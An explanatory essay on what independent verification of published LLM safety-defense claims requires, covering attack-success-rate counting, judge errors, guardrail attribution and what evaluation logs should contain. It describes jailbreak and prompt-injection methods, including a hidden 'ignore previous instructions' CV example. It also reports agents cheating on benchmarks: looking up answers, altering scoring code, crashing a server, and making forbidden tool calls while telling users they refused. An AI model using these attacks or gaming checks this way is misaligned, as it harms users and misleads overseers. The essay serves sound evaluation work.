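# What independent verification of published AI safety defense claims should require

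## What a published defense claim asserts

Large language models are AI systems that write text, and increasingly operate other software, in response to text input. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a weapon, but users keep finding wordings that get past the refusals. A defense is any measure meant to stop attackers from making a model do harm. In a defense claim, researchers or companies publish figures for how well their defense works, usually a low attack success rate. Users, policymakers, investors and insurers depend on these claims, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that they need reliable ways to check whether the promised safeguards exist.

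An outsider can check a defense claim by re-reading the evaluation's logs (the stored prompts, responses, settings and verdicts), rerunning the released code, or building a new attack aimed at the defense. These checks test different things, and most of the confusion about what it means to "verify" a defense comes from treating them as stronger and weaker versions of one check.

### Attacks and defenses

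A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer meant it to refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, catalogs the main techniques. Some users ask the model to play a character without scruples, or write the request in an encoding such as Base64 that the model can read but that was rare in its safety training. Others use a program to generate jailbreaks. The best-known program, GCG, searches for a string of characters that, when added after a harmful request, makes the model more likely to begin its answer with something like "Sure".

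Prompt injection involves a third party. The attacker hides instructions in data that the model will read on someone else's behalf, and the victim is usually the user. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. A candidate puts hidden text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The attack can work because a language model has no separate channels for instructions and data; it predicts the next piece of text from everything in front of it. (NIST calls this "indirect" prompt injection and uses "direct" for instructions that the user types in.)

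An attacker who has the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can also attempt harmful fine-tuning. This is a short round of extra training that changes the model itself to remove its refusals.

Most defenses work by prompting, training or filtering. A prompting defense adds text to the model's input. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the untrusted document so that the model reads the request last. A training defense trains the model to withstand a collection of known attacks, in the hope that it will also withstand others. A filter, or guardrail, is a separate component that screens the model's inputs or outputs and can block them. NIST warns that attackers can fool filters too, and that a filter may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects. A few defenses instead alter the model's internal state while it runs.

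### How an evaluation arrives at a percentage

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) divides the usual evaluation into stages. Researchers take a list of harmful requests, commonly 100 to 500, run an attack that rewrites or adds to each request, and collect the model's responses. A judge then decides for each response whether the attack succeeded. The judge can be a person, but is usually a classifier or another language model because people are slow and expensive. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of responses judged to be successes.

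A share of what, though? The name suggests a share of attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published ASRs generally give the share of attack *goals* that the attacker reached, and that papers differ in how many tries they allow per goal. This matters a great deal. If one try succeeds with probability *p*, then at least one of *K* independent tries succeeds with probability

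1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* = 1% and *K* = 392, the result is 98%, so the same model, attack and judge give an ASR of 1% under one counting rule and 98% under the other. The figure of 392 comes from an earlier paper, which reported 89% for its own jailbreak and 31% for GCG after sampling 392 responses per request for its own method and one for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent a set of harmful requests to Llama 2 7B with no jailbreak, drew 50 responses to each at a setting that makes the output more random, and reached 83%. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

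The counting rule is part of the threat model, the set of assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, access, resources and goals. An attacker with white-box access has the weights and can observe the model's internals, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. The attack budget covers queries, computing time, money and human hours, and it varies widely between standard methods. According to Beyer and colleagues, GCG at its default settings passes text through the model 256,000 times for each harmful request, while PAIR, which uses a second language model to keep rewording the prompt, requires at most 60 responses from the target.

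The threat model also has to say whether the attacker may adapt to the defense. A static attack predates the defense and is used unchanged, while an adaptive attack is designed or optimized against the particular defense under test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve published defenses with adaptive attacks. They criticize most evaluations of language-model defenses for either reusing a fixed collection of old attack prompts or running a generic algorithm without adjusting it to the defense.

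### One sentence with four meanings

The sentence "the defense cuts attack success from 61% to 2%" is close to the wording in *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). It can mean four things, and each can be true while the others are false.

A published defense claim can mean that the recorded verdicts add up to the reported figures. Suppose the log holds 450 responses from the defended model and the judge marked nine of them as successful attacks. Anyone with the log can divide nine by 450 and get 2%. This check is basic, but outsiders often cannot attempt it. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that definitions of attack success rate (ASR) were frequently ambiguous and that the code for computing it was often missing from the released materials.

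It can also mean that the verdicts are correct, in the sense that 2% of the responses really were harmful. Here the judge's errors come in. Write α for the true success rate, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR for the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. In the simplest case, with one response per request, the expected result is

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

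A judge that detects only one in five successful attacks and has no false positives will report a 2% attack success rate when the true rate is 10%. Even a judge with good overall accuracy can distort a comparison between two systems. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which attacks succeed half the time on both systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46% because the balance of false positives and false negatives differs between the systems. The same problem can arise when comparing a model with and without a defense, especially if the defense changes the style of the answers.

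Errors on this scale do occur. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran five common attack methods on four models, used one automated judge to pick out the apparent successes, and had people label 6,642 of them. The labelers rated only 1,437 as harmful. Four other widely used judges, tested on a balanced selection of these responses, did little better on average than a coin flip. Although false alarms make attacks look stronger, they can also exaggerate a defense's effect by inflating the "before" figure of 61%. Missed harmful answers would make a figure of 2% too low, but the study cannot show how many the first judge missed, because no one labeled the responses it had passed as safe. The labelers also counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions would not have worked. A stricter standard would give different figures for the same responses.

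A third reading is that running the released code reproduces the published figures. Beyer and colleagues show that this can't be taken for granted. They ran GCG against one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, several times, changing only details that a careful researcher might reasonably choose either way: the template that formats the conversation, the filter for unusable characters, and the numerical precision of the weights. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, lowered it to 47%. Released code specifies many of these choices, which a paper's text often omits. A successful rerun is therefore useful evidence about the experiment, but much weaker evidence that the verdicts are correct, because rerunning the same judge repeats its systematic mistakes.

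Finally, a defense claim can mean that an attacker who knows about the defense would also fail. Most people who choose a model because of a defense claim need this to be true. Verifying it requires trying a new attack, because neither stored responses to an old attack nor code that reruns it can establish it.

| What "from 61% to 2%" may mean | Re-reading the logs | Rerunning the authors' code | Building an adaptive attack |
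|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded verdicts add up to these figures | Settles it, if the log is complete | No bearing: a rerun produces new verdicts | No bearing |
| The verdicts are correct | Tests it, when people or a better judge rescore the stored responses | Tests it only if a different judge scores the new responses | No bearing on the old verdicts |
| The released code gives the figures again | No bearing | Settles it, for the settings used | No bearing |
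| An attacker who knows the defense would also fail | No bearing, unless the log records an adaptive attack | No bearing, unless the code contains an adaptive attack | Tests it: a success refutes the claim, a failure supports it only up to the budget spent |

Rescoring, in the table's second row, means applying a new judge or counting rule to stored responses without querying the model again.

Chouldechova and colleagues offer a comparison with medicine. "In this trial 65% of treated patients survived" describes the people in the trial, while "the treatment works" is an inference about patients outside it. Similarly, a total of the verdicts is descriptive, while a statement about future attackers is an inference. The comparison makes defense claims look somewhat stronger than they are, because attackers, unlike diseases, can read the published results and change their behavior.

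### Why security goes by the worst case

In the nineteenth century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A defense that holds only while attackers do not know its design fails this standard.

An average attack success rate over a test set doesn't show how well a defense will hold up against real attackers, because they don't choose their methods at random from the researchers' list. Suppose a defense faces nine attacks, stops eight of them completely and lets the ninth through 18% of the time. The average is 2%, but an attacker who tries all nine will soon settle on the ninth. The JBShield average similarly includes an attack that still succeeded 36% of the time on one of the five models. Attackers can also keep trying. If every try had an independent 2% chance of success, fifty tries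 would give the attacker a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

People disagree about how much a partial defense is worth. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) argues that a fix that works 99% of the time is not good enough. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. A standard programming technique prevents SQL injection entirely when applied properly, and Willison argues that databases on the internet would be unsafe if it worked only 99% of the time. David C thinks that prompt injection may never have a fix of this kind. He advises builders to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, limit what the model can do, and beware of any product whose makers claim it can "stop" prompt injection.

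A defense that blocks most known jailbreaks is useful against the many people who copy a prompt from a forum and give up when it fails, and an average over static attacks is a sensible estimate for that threat model. A claim that doesn't specify the attacker is a problem because readers will assume one of their own. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the design and has ample computing power, so that the result reflects the strength of the defense rather than the attacker's limited resources. They accept that some defenses, like ordinary encryption, protect by requiring too much computation to break, but they do not count a defense as secure in that way if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in a day. NIST cautions that an evaluation measures vulnerability at one moment and may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could find.

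### What "independent" can mean

Everyone in this debate supports independent checks, but "independent" can refer to at least four conditions, and a check can meet one without meeting the others.

The most obvious condition is that the people who verify a claim are not the people who made it. Brundage and colleagues want to move away from companies "grading their own homework", and they propose cooling-off periods for staff who move between AI developers and auditors, in either direction.

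An outsider who reruns a released script that counts refusals wrongly will get the same wrong count. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI companies, lists "methodological independence" among the things that outside assessment can add, and Brundage and colleagues ask that auditors define their own measures and criteria instead of validating the ones a company has picked. Rerunning released code cannot provide this independence. Rescoring with a new judge can provide it in part, and an adaptive attack that the outsider designs provides it almost by definition.

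An assessor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, so Brundage and colleagues would require disclosure of financial ties and rules that stop companies from shopping around for a favorable auditor. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. Pooling the money would make each assessor less dependent on the company it assesses, but assessors as a group would still depend on the industry. Government bodies avoid that particular dependence. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, attributes the legitimacy of outside evaluators to their lack of conflicts of interest, including in choosing which risks to test. It does not think the science is mature enough for such evaluations to certify a system as safe.

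The last condition is freedom to publish, which is the hardest for outsiders to see. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers who give assessors non-public access usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms rarely become public, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A graduate student who downloads a defense and breaks it can post the result immediately, while a hired team with far better access may need permission. A report that skilled attackers failed to break a defense is therefore weaker evidence if the company could have withheld a report that they succeeded.

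## Re-reading released logs: recounting, rescoring and attribution

If a team publishes a complete and accurate log of its evaluation, a reader can recount the verdicts, have another judge rescore the stored responses, work out which part of the system produced each refusal, and check the transcripts for mistakes in the test itself. Most of this needs no access to the model. How an outsider could know that the log is complete and accurate is a separate problem.

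Re-reading logs is a form of replay, in which the reader works from responses the model has already given. A rerun produces new responses, which may differ from the old ones. Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) make this distinction in *BioFirewall*, which reports on their software for screening genome-editing plans. They mark each main result according to whether outsiders can regenerate it from public source data, can only recompute it from stored outputs, or need data from elsewhere. A DeepSeek model that they tested as an alternative screener caught 78% of a set of toxin-like sequences, but an earlier measurement had given 0%. They attribute such differences to instability across model versions. Someone who reruns an experiment on a commercial service may therefore fail to reproduce an honestly reported figure, whereas a replay reproduces the figure exactly, including any mistakes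 in it.

A replay is limited by what the team stored. For one of their experiments, Mahaboob Ali and colleagues kept the verdict on each response but not the response itself, so a reader can recount the verdicts but can't rescore the responses.

### Recounting the verdicts

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on several choices that a reader with the log can make differently, such as the number of tries per request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, with no jailbreak. From a log like that, a reader can calculate the share of requests with at least one success for any number of tries up to 100.

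Evaluators also have to choose whether to count partial successes. In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) test prompt injection against models that operate business software such as Gmail and Salesforce, and they offer a guardrail against it. Their judge can return "success", "partial" or "fail". If partial successes count, the guardrail cuts the ASR on Claude Haiku 4.5 from 87.1% to 11.0%. If only full successes count, it cuts the ASR from 75.5% to 6.7%. The guardrail looks good either way, but the 6.7% can't be fairly compared with a rate from a paper that counts partial successes.

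The choice of denominator also affects the attack success rate (ASR). Dingeto and Leeney define their ASR to exclude scenarios in which their attack generator broke down, but in describing their experiments they say they counted these as failed attacks. At most 14 of 215 scenarios per model are affected, so the difference is modest. Anyone with the log could check in minutes which method they used.

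Empty responses can make a bigger difference. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked Anthropic's models with 7,826 harmful requests. One attack, TAP, has an attacker model grow a tree of candidate prompts and prune the weak ones. It succeeded on 8.5% of the requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5, but Fable 5 often returned nothing. Among the attempts that drew an answer, the rates were 10.1% and 9.7%, so the gap nearly disappears. Both calculations are correct. A company should use all attempts to learn how often harmful text came out, and only the answered ones to learn how well the model resists once it engages.

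Franco's log also allows a recount by number of judges. Five models from different companies voted on each of the 6,840 attempts that an initial scorer had flagged. The strictest, Gemini 3.8 Flash, called 20.0% of them harmful, and the most lenient, GPT-6 Astra Pro, 66.5%. Because Franco kept every vote, a reader can recalculate the ASR for any number of votes that an attempt needs to count as a jailbreak:

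| Model | One vote | Two votes | Three votes | Four votes (Franco's choice) | All five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 4.13% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 9.91% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.75% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate at every threshold, but the order of the other two models depends on the threshold. Opus 4.8 is the weakest if one or two votes are enough, and Fable 5.1 is the weakest if three or more are needed. Franco also used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, so Fable 5.1's row is not strictly comparable. A recount can't recover successful attacks that the initial scorer missed, because the five judges never saw them.

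### Rescoring the stored responses

Changing the judge can change a result far more than changing the threshold. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight jailbreak methods on three open models and scored the results in three ways. A keyword check counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A trained classifier gave each response a risk score. Qwen3-30B scored each response using StrongREJECT, a published rubric that covers whether the response refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

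One of the methods translates the harmful request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and translates the answer back. Its ASR was 96.0% under the keyword check and 62.7% under the classifier, the highest of the eight methods on both, but 2.7% under Qwen3, the lowest. Much of the difference arose because the model often just translated the request back into English. Nguyen and colleagues found this in 31 of the 50 final answers they read from one model, Vicuna. Such an answer contains no refusal, but also nothing harmful that the attacker didn't already have.

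No judge was always stricter, so readers cannot apply a single discount. The classifier gave 0% to DeepInception, a method that hides the request in layers of fiction, while Qwen3 gave it 37.3%. Some methods produce several responses per request. For these, the classifier scored only one response, chosen by a separate program, while the other two procedures considered all of them. The gaps therefore reflect both the judge and the selection. Nguyen and colleagues note that a fair comparison of judges requires the same saved responses, which a log provides.

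The problem extends to multi-turn jailbreaks, where a model may refuse the final request after giving away useful information earlier. *MT-JailBench* (2026) compared the attacks' success rates under their own judges with their rates when three judges all had to agree. The rates fell most for attacks whose own judges gave lenient yes-or-no verdicts.

High agreement between judges does not rule out errors that favor a defense. Dingeto and Leeney had GPT-5.4 rescore 178 attempts in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had been attacker, target and judge. The two judges agreed on 92.1%. In 11 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.4 saw harm where Haiku had recorded a failed attack, and in the other three Haiku had recorded harm where GPT-5.4 saw none. Dingeto and Leeney conclude that Haiku did not inflate the ASR by judging its own work, which is a fair reading for an attack benchmark. For a defense claim, though,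 the same tendency to miss successful attacks in the guarded runs would make the guardrail look better than it is.

Judges can also be wrong together, so at some point a person has to read the responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which used human labels to show how badly judges can do on jailbroken responses, found some requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human labels. When all the other judges had misjudged a response, the remaining judge did much worse than usual; one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%. Adjusting the threshold didn't help much either, since one judge's scores barely separated harmful from harmless responses at any cutoff.

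### Correcting for the judge's errors

People don't have to read all of them. If they label a sample, the sample yields the judge's error rates, and a reader can use these to correct the total. This takes the two rates that appeared earlier as TPR and FPR: the judge's recall, or the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its false-positive rate. In these terms the formula for one response per request is

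measured ASR = recall × true ASR + false-positive rate × (1 − true ASR)

Collecting the terms that contain the true ASR gives

measured ASR = false-positive rate + (recall − false-positive rate) × true ASR

and therefore

true ASR = (measured ASR − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator of 1978, a standard way to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges and estimates their error rates from a human-labeled calibration set.

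The figures in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) can be used to try it. Gao compared four judges with human majority votes on 596 responses from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The HarmBench project's own classifier had a precision of 0.835 (83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful), a recall of 0.974 and an accuracy of 0.901. Gao doesn't list false-positive rates, but they can be calculated from precision, recall and accuracy.

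Let *H* be the number of harmful responses. The classifier catches 0.974*H* of them and misses 0.026*H*. These catches are 83.5% of the responses it flags, so it flags 0.974*H* / 0.835 = 1.166*H* responses, of which 0.192*H* are false positives. Misses and false positives together come to about 0.218*H*. An accuracy of 0.901 on 596 responses means 59 errors, so *H* is about 270, which leaves 326 harmless responses. The classifier therefore wrongly flags about 0.192 × 270 = 52 of the 326 harmless responses, or 16%.

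The same steps work for Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model that Gao prompted to act as a judge. Its recall of 0.174 means it catches 47 of the 270 harmful responses, and its precision of 0.940 means it flags 50 in all. Three of those 50 are therefore false positives, and 3 of 326 is 0.9%.

If an attack truly succeeds 20% of the time, scoring with the classifier will give a success rate of 0.974 × 0.20 + 0.16 × 0.80, or about 32%, and scoring with Qwen2.5-7B will give 0.174 × 0.20 + 0.009 × 0.80, or about 4%.

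| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied false-positive rate | Measured ASR when the true ASR is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 16.0% | 32% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 12.6% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.9% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.6% | 2% |

Phi-3.5-mini comes closest only because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out at this rate. All three prompted judges are small open models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so a current frontier model might do much better. The check is cheap, since Gao ran everything on one free graphics processor.

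Gao recommends a simpler correction, multiplying the measured ASR by the judge's precision. This would turn the classifier's 32% into 27% rather than 20%. But precision depends on how common harmful responses are. They made up 45% of Gao's set, and in a set where they make up 20%, the same classifier's precision drops to about 60% because it has more harmless responses to flag by mistake. For Qwen2.5-7B, the multiplication moves the figure further from the truth because that judge's main error is missing harmful responses. Gao acknowledges that the method doesn't correct for low recall.

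The full formula becomes unstable when its denominator, recall minus false-positive rate (Youden's *J*), is small. For the HarmBench classifier, *J* is 0.81, so an error of one percentage point in the measured ASR grows to 1.2 points after correction. For Qwen2.5-7B, *J* is 0.16, and the same error grows to six points. If Qwen2.5-7B had produced six false positives in the calibration set instead of three, its corrected estimate would have been 15% instead of 20%.

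A worse problem is that error rates measured on one set of responses may not hold for another. If a paper reports an ASR of 2% using the HarmBench classifier, the formula with Gao's error rates gives an impossible true ASR of −17%. A judge that flags 16% of harmless responses would be very unlikely to produce an ASR of 2%, so its false-positive rate on that paper's responses must have been far lower. This is plausible if most of them were plain refusals, which are easy to recognize.

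*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested the same classifier on other responses and found accuracy as low as 45% on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to unmodified harmful requests, whereas Gao measured 90%. The two results are compatible because another judge had already flagged every response in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which removed most of the easy refusals. Neither figure can be assumed to hold for a new defense. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested no defenses, and it warns that defenses that make a model produce garbled text may confuse judges further.

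The danger is greatest when comparing models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied comparisons in which researchers measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and use them to correct both models' scores. On biology questions from an ordinary knowledge test, one judge had a *J* of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Sharing the error rates can lead to a confident conclusion that the better model is worse. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring and reporting *J* for each model separately.

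A defense may well change how a model's answers read, so comparing the model with and without it is also a comparison between two models. In Gao, putting a single refusal sentence in front of otherwise unchanged harmful answers reversed 83% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct "harmful" verdicts. A defense that only added that sentence would lower this judge's measured ASR from 4.2% to 1.3% without preventing any harm, assuming the false-positive rate stayed the same. Real models do write such answers. In a small sample of jailbreaks that all five of Franco's judges had confirmed, about a fifth opened with refusing, defensive or educational language and then supplied what the attacker wanted. Franco warns against judging from the opening lines alone.

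A reader who wants to correct a defense claim should therefore label responses from both the defended and undefended runs, including responses that the judge passed as safe. The passed responses take the most work. In the earlier example, the judge flagged nine of 450 defended responses, and those nine are quick to read. But if the reader checked 100 of the other 441 and found none harmful, up to about 3% of the 441 could still be harmful at 95% confidence, and the true ASR could be as high as about 5%. For a log of this size, it makes more sense to read every response.

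### Which component refused

Even if every verdict is correct, the defense may not have caused the refusals. A guardrail usually sits in front of a model that can also refuse by itself, and the published rate counts both kinds of refusal. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) show in *0%, 45%, or 99%* how to separate the two using stored responses.

The guardrails they studied return a fixed refusal sentence when they judge an input unsafe, and the model never receives that input. A blocked prompt therefore can't also produce a refusal from the model. Zhang and colleagues count the responses that match the fixed sentence exactly, then have a judge count refusals among the rest. They insist on an exact match because a search for similar wording would credit the guardrail with the model's own refusals. The guardrail's share is

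guardrail blocks / (guardrail blocks + model refusals)

They applied this to WildGuard, a text-only guardrail, placed in front of two open models that accept text and images. The attacks disguised each harmful request, for example as a code-completion exercise or a problem in formal logic. Each test used 100 prompts.

| What the guardrail read | Guardrail blocks | Model refusals | Guardrail's share | Possible in real use? |
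|---|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All | 0% | Yes |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% | Yes |
| The original request, before the attacker disguised it | 98 | About 1 | 99% | No |

The guardrail, models, requests and judge were the same in all three rows, and a results table would normally describe those rows in the same words.

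The result in the 0% row does not depend on disguising the requests. In a test on a third model, Zhang and colleagues put harmful requests in an image as plain, readable text, with only a standard sentence as the text prompt. WildGuard had blocked all 100 requests when they were written as text, but it blocked none when they were in images. It also blocked no harmless image requests, because it never receives an image's content.

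The overall refusal rate can hide whether the guardrail or the model behind it refused a request. With InternVL3-8B, 91 of 100 image requests were refused when a text-only guardrail was in place, and all 100 were refused with a guardrail that reads images. The text-only guardrail produced none of the 91 refusals, while the other produced 99 of the 100. The difference showed in the overall rate with Pixtral-12B, a more compliant model. It complied with 60% of such requests when undefended, about 60% with either of two text-only guardrails, and 2% with the guardrail that reads images.

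The 99% row comes from a flaw in the evaluation. An attacker disguises a request so that the defense won't detect it, but a benchmark stores the original alongside the disguised version. If the evaluation code passes the original to the guardrail, the guardrail checks text that no deployed defense would receive. With this flaw, WildGuard brought the ASR down to 1%. When it checked the disguised requests instead, the ASR was between 25% and 48%, compared with 39% to 60% for the undefended models. WildGuard therefore lowered the ASR by 9 to 20 percentage points, but the flaw made the reduction look three to six times as large.

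How much a defense gains from this flaw depends on how the defense works. ECSO, a defense for models that read images, has the model check its own first answer and, if the answer seems harmful, write a new one from a caption of the image. In the most extreme case, ECSO appeared to cut the ASR by 63 points with the original request, but by only 3 points, a statistically insignificant change, with the disguised one. SemanticSmooth, which paraphrases the input several times and takes a majority vote, gained nothing from the flaw. It cut the ASR of one attack on InternVL3-8B from 57% to 2–3% in both versions of the test.

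Zhang and colleagues had preregistered a prediction that ECSO would benefit at the stage where it checks for harm, but replacing the text at that stage alone made no measurable difference. The effect came mainly from the stage that writes the new answer. There, the test had replaced the disguised request with the plain harmful one, which the model readily refuses, so ECSO faced an easier attack.

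It isn't clear how many published results this flaw has affected. The evaluation's reference code stores only one version of each prompt, so anyone who adapts it faithfully can reproduce the flaw without noticing. Zhang and colleagues examined four other evaluation programs and a popular benchmark and found that several made the mistake easy to make. They found no published figure that the mistake had inflated, and the only actual case they cite is their own comparison with ECSO. They devised the split after collecting their first data, but then registered predictions and confirmed them on 20 new combinations of conditions.

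The guardrail's share overstates the harm it prevents, because the guardrail acts first and its share includes requests that the model would have refused anyway. With the code-completion attack on InternVL3-8B, it blocked 28 of 100 prompts but lowered the ASR by only 9 points, from 57% to 48%. To calculate that reduction, a reader also needs the log of the undefended model. A reader needs a log of harmless requests too, because a defense can reach an ASR of zero by refusing everything. On Google's Gemini models, the setup with the best safety figures in the study refused between 74% and 100% of comparable harmless requests.

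The method works only for defenses that leave a recognizable mark on the output, and retraining a model to refuse leaves none. To discover that a defense read the wrong text, a reader needs a log of what each component received, not just the attacker's prompt and the final response. Prompts and responses alone should still raise suspicion if a guardrail blocks 98 of 100 well-disguised requests.

### Reading the transcripts of agents

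An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a mail program. Tests of agents usually record only whether the task succeeded, often based on an automatic check of the final state. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which the transcripts showed that the recorded result was misleading. Some agents had found the answers online or altered the scoring code. Others had failed because a tool was missing or the grader was too strict.

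Their own case study is τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks on which the more capable agents did worse. A language model then compared the transcripts with the official answers, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline policy given to the agent; in eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous; and in eight, the database or the grading was faulty.

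Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent completed five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that agents had scored under 2% on the removed tasks. Removing the half of a test on which everyone scores almost nothing always roughly doubles the average, so the doubling adds no evidence that the tasks were faulty beyond the manual checks.

The transcripts also showed behavior that the scores did not reflect. On 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's rules. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

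CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own past evaluations for cheating and published the results in 2025. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, it found that GPT-5 had solved a puzzle by finding the solution online in three cases, and o3 in one. On SWE-bench Verified, where the task is to fix faults in real software, o4-mini passed the tests on five of 498 tasks without properly fixing the fault. On CVE-Bench, where an agent is supposed to exploit a particular software vulnerability, GPT-4o instead flooded the target server with random data until it stopped responding, and the automatic grader counted this as a success. Successful cheating was rare on most of the benchmarks, though attempts were common.

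These were tests of ability, in which cheating makes a model look more capable. In a test of a defense, many of the same faults would make the defense look stronger. If a tool fails and the agent never opens the email with the hidden instructions, an outcome-only score records a failed attack. The same happens if the agent obeys the instructions in a way the grader didn't anticipate. A reader of the transcripts should first check that the attack reached the model.

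Kirgis and colleagues advise deciding in advance which kind of error matters most. A review looking for rare incidents should mainly avoid missing them, because people can easily discard a few false alarms. A claim of a very low attack success rate calls for the same approach. CAISI took this approach, starting with "overzealous" model reviewers and having people check what they flagged. It found that the model reviewers did better when several models voted and when they were given the intended solution. CAISI cautions that its method could still have missed cases.

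One objection to using models to review transcripts is that it brings back the problem of unreliable judges. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behavior in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the whole task, and that reading a few logs closely is more useful than doing additional runs. Their reply seems right for clear-cut events such as a failed tool call, but it is less convincing for deciding whether an answer is harmful, because model judges have matched human labels poorly on that question.

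Published transcripts also remain useful when someone finds a new problem. Agents on SWE-bench could look up future versions of the code they were meant to repair, and once this became known, outsiders used the public logs to work out how much it had affected the rankings. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that those evaluators had run the same benchmark without internet access, while its own agents had been online.

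### Attacks that nobody tried

Rescoring and careful attribution can only correct the results for attacks that are in the log. Against Opus 4.8, Franco made 46,956 attempts with fixed disguises such as encodings, ciphers and role-play templates, and 80 succeeded, or 0.17%. TAP, which revises its prompts in response to the model's answers, succeeded in 667 of 7,826 attempts, or 8.5%. If Franco had run only the fixed disguises, the log would have had six times as many attempts as the one for TAP, but recounting or rescoring them would not have revealed the weakness that TAP exposed.

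## Whether the released record is complete and unaltered

Besides the attacks that nobody tried, a log may be missing crashed runs, settings that seemed unimportant, or whole experiments with disappointing results. A dishonest team may also have edited the verdicts. Rereading the log rarely reveals these omissions or edits, because a carefully selected or forged log looks like any other.

### What a release should contain

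To recompute an attack success rate (ASR) and judge what it means, an outsider needs the following:

| What to release | Why an outsider needs it |
|---|---|
| Every prompt exactly as sent, including the system prompt | To confirm that the attack reached the model |
| Every response in full and, for agents, every tool call and its result | To rescore the responses with another judge |
| The exact model version and the numerical precision of its weights | To know which model the figures describe |
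| Sampling settings, random seeds, date and number of tries per request | To recalculate the ASR under another counting rule, or repeat the test |
| What the guardrail received and what it decided | To separate the guardrail's refusals from the model's own |
| The judge's model version, its full instructions and each verdict | To recount the verdicts and look for judge errors |
| Runs that crashed, timed out or that the team discarded, with reasons | To check the denominator and look for selection |

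Tool calls are easy to overlook. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) re-examined the released records of GAP, a test of whether agents refuse harmful requests. The agent's written answer was safe in 4,855 cases, but in 1,002 of these (20.6%) the agent made a forbidden tool call, almost always while telling the user that it refused. A log of only the written answers would not have shown these calls.

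The same paper gives an example of how much a score can depend on unreleased details. LLaMA-65B scored 63.7 on the knowledge test MMLU under one evaluation program and 48.8 under another. The programs used different prompt templates and different rules for extracting answers from the model's text, and neither came with the prompts, responses or grading inputs. With the responses, a reader could have applied one program's extraction rule to the other's output and seen how much of the 14.9-point gap remained. Any remaining gap would come from the prompts, and studying their effect would require new responses.

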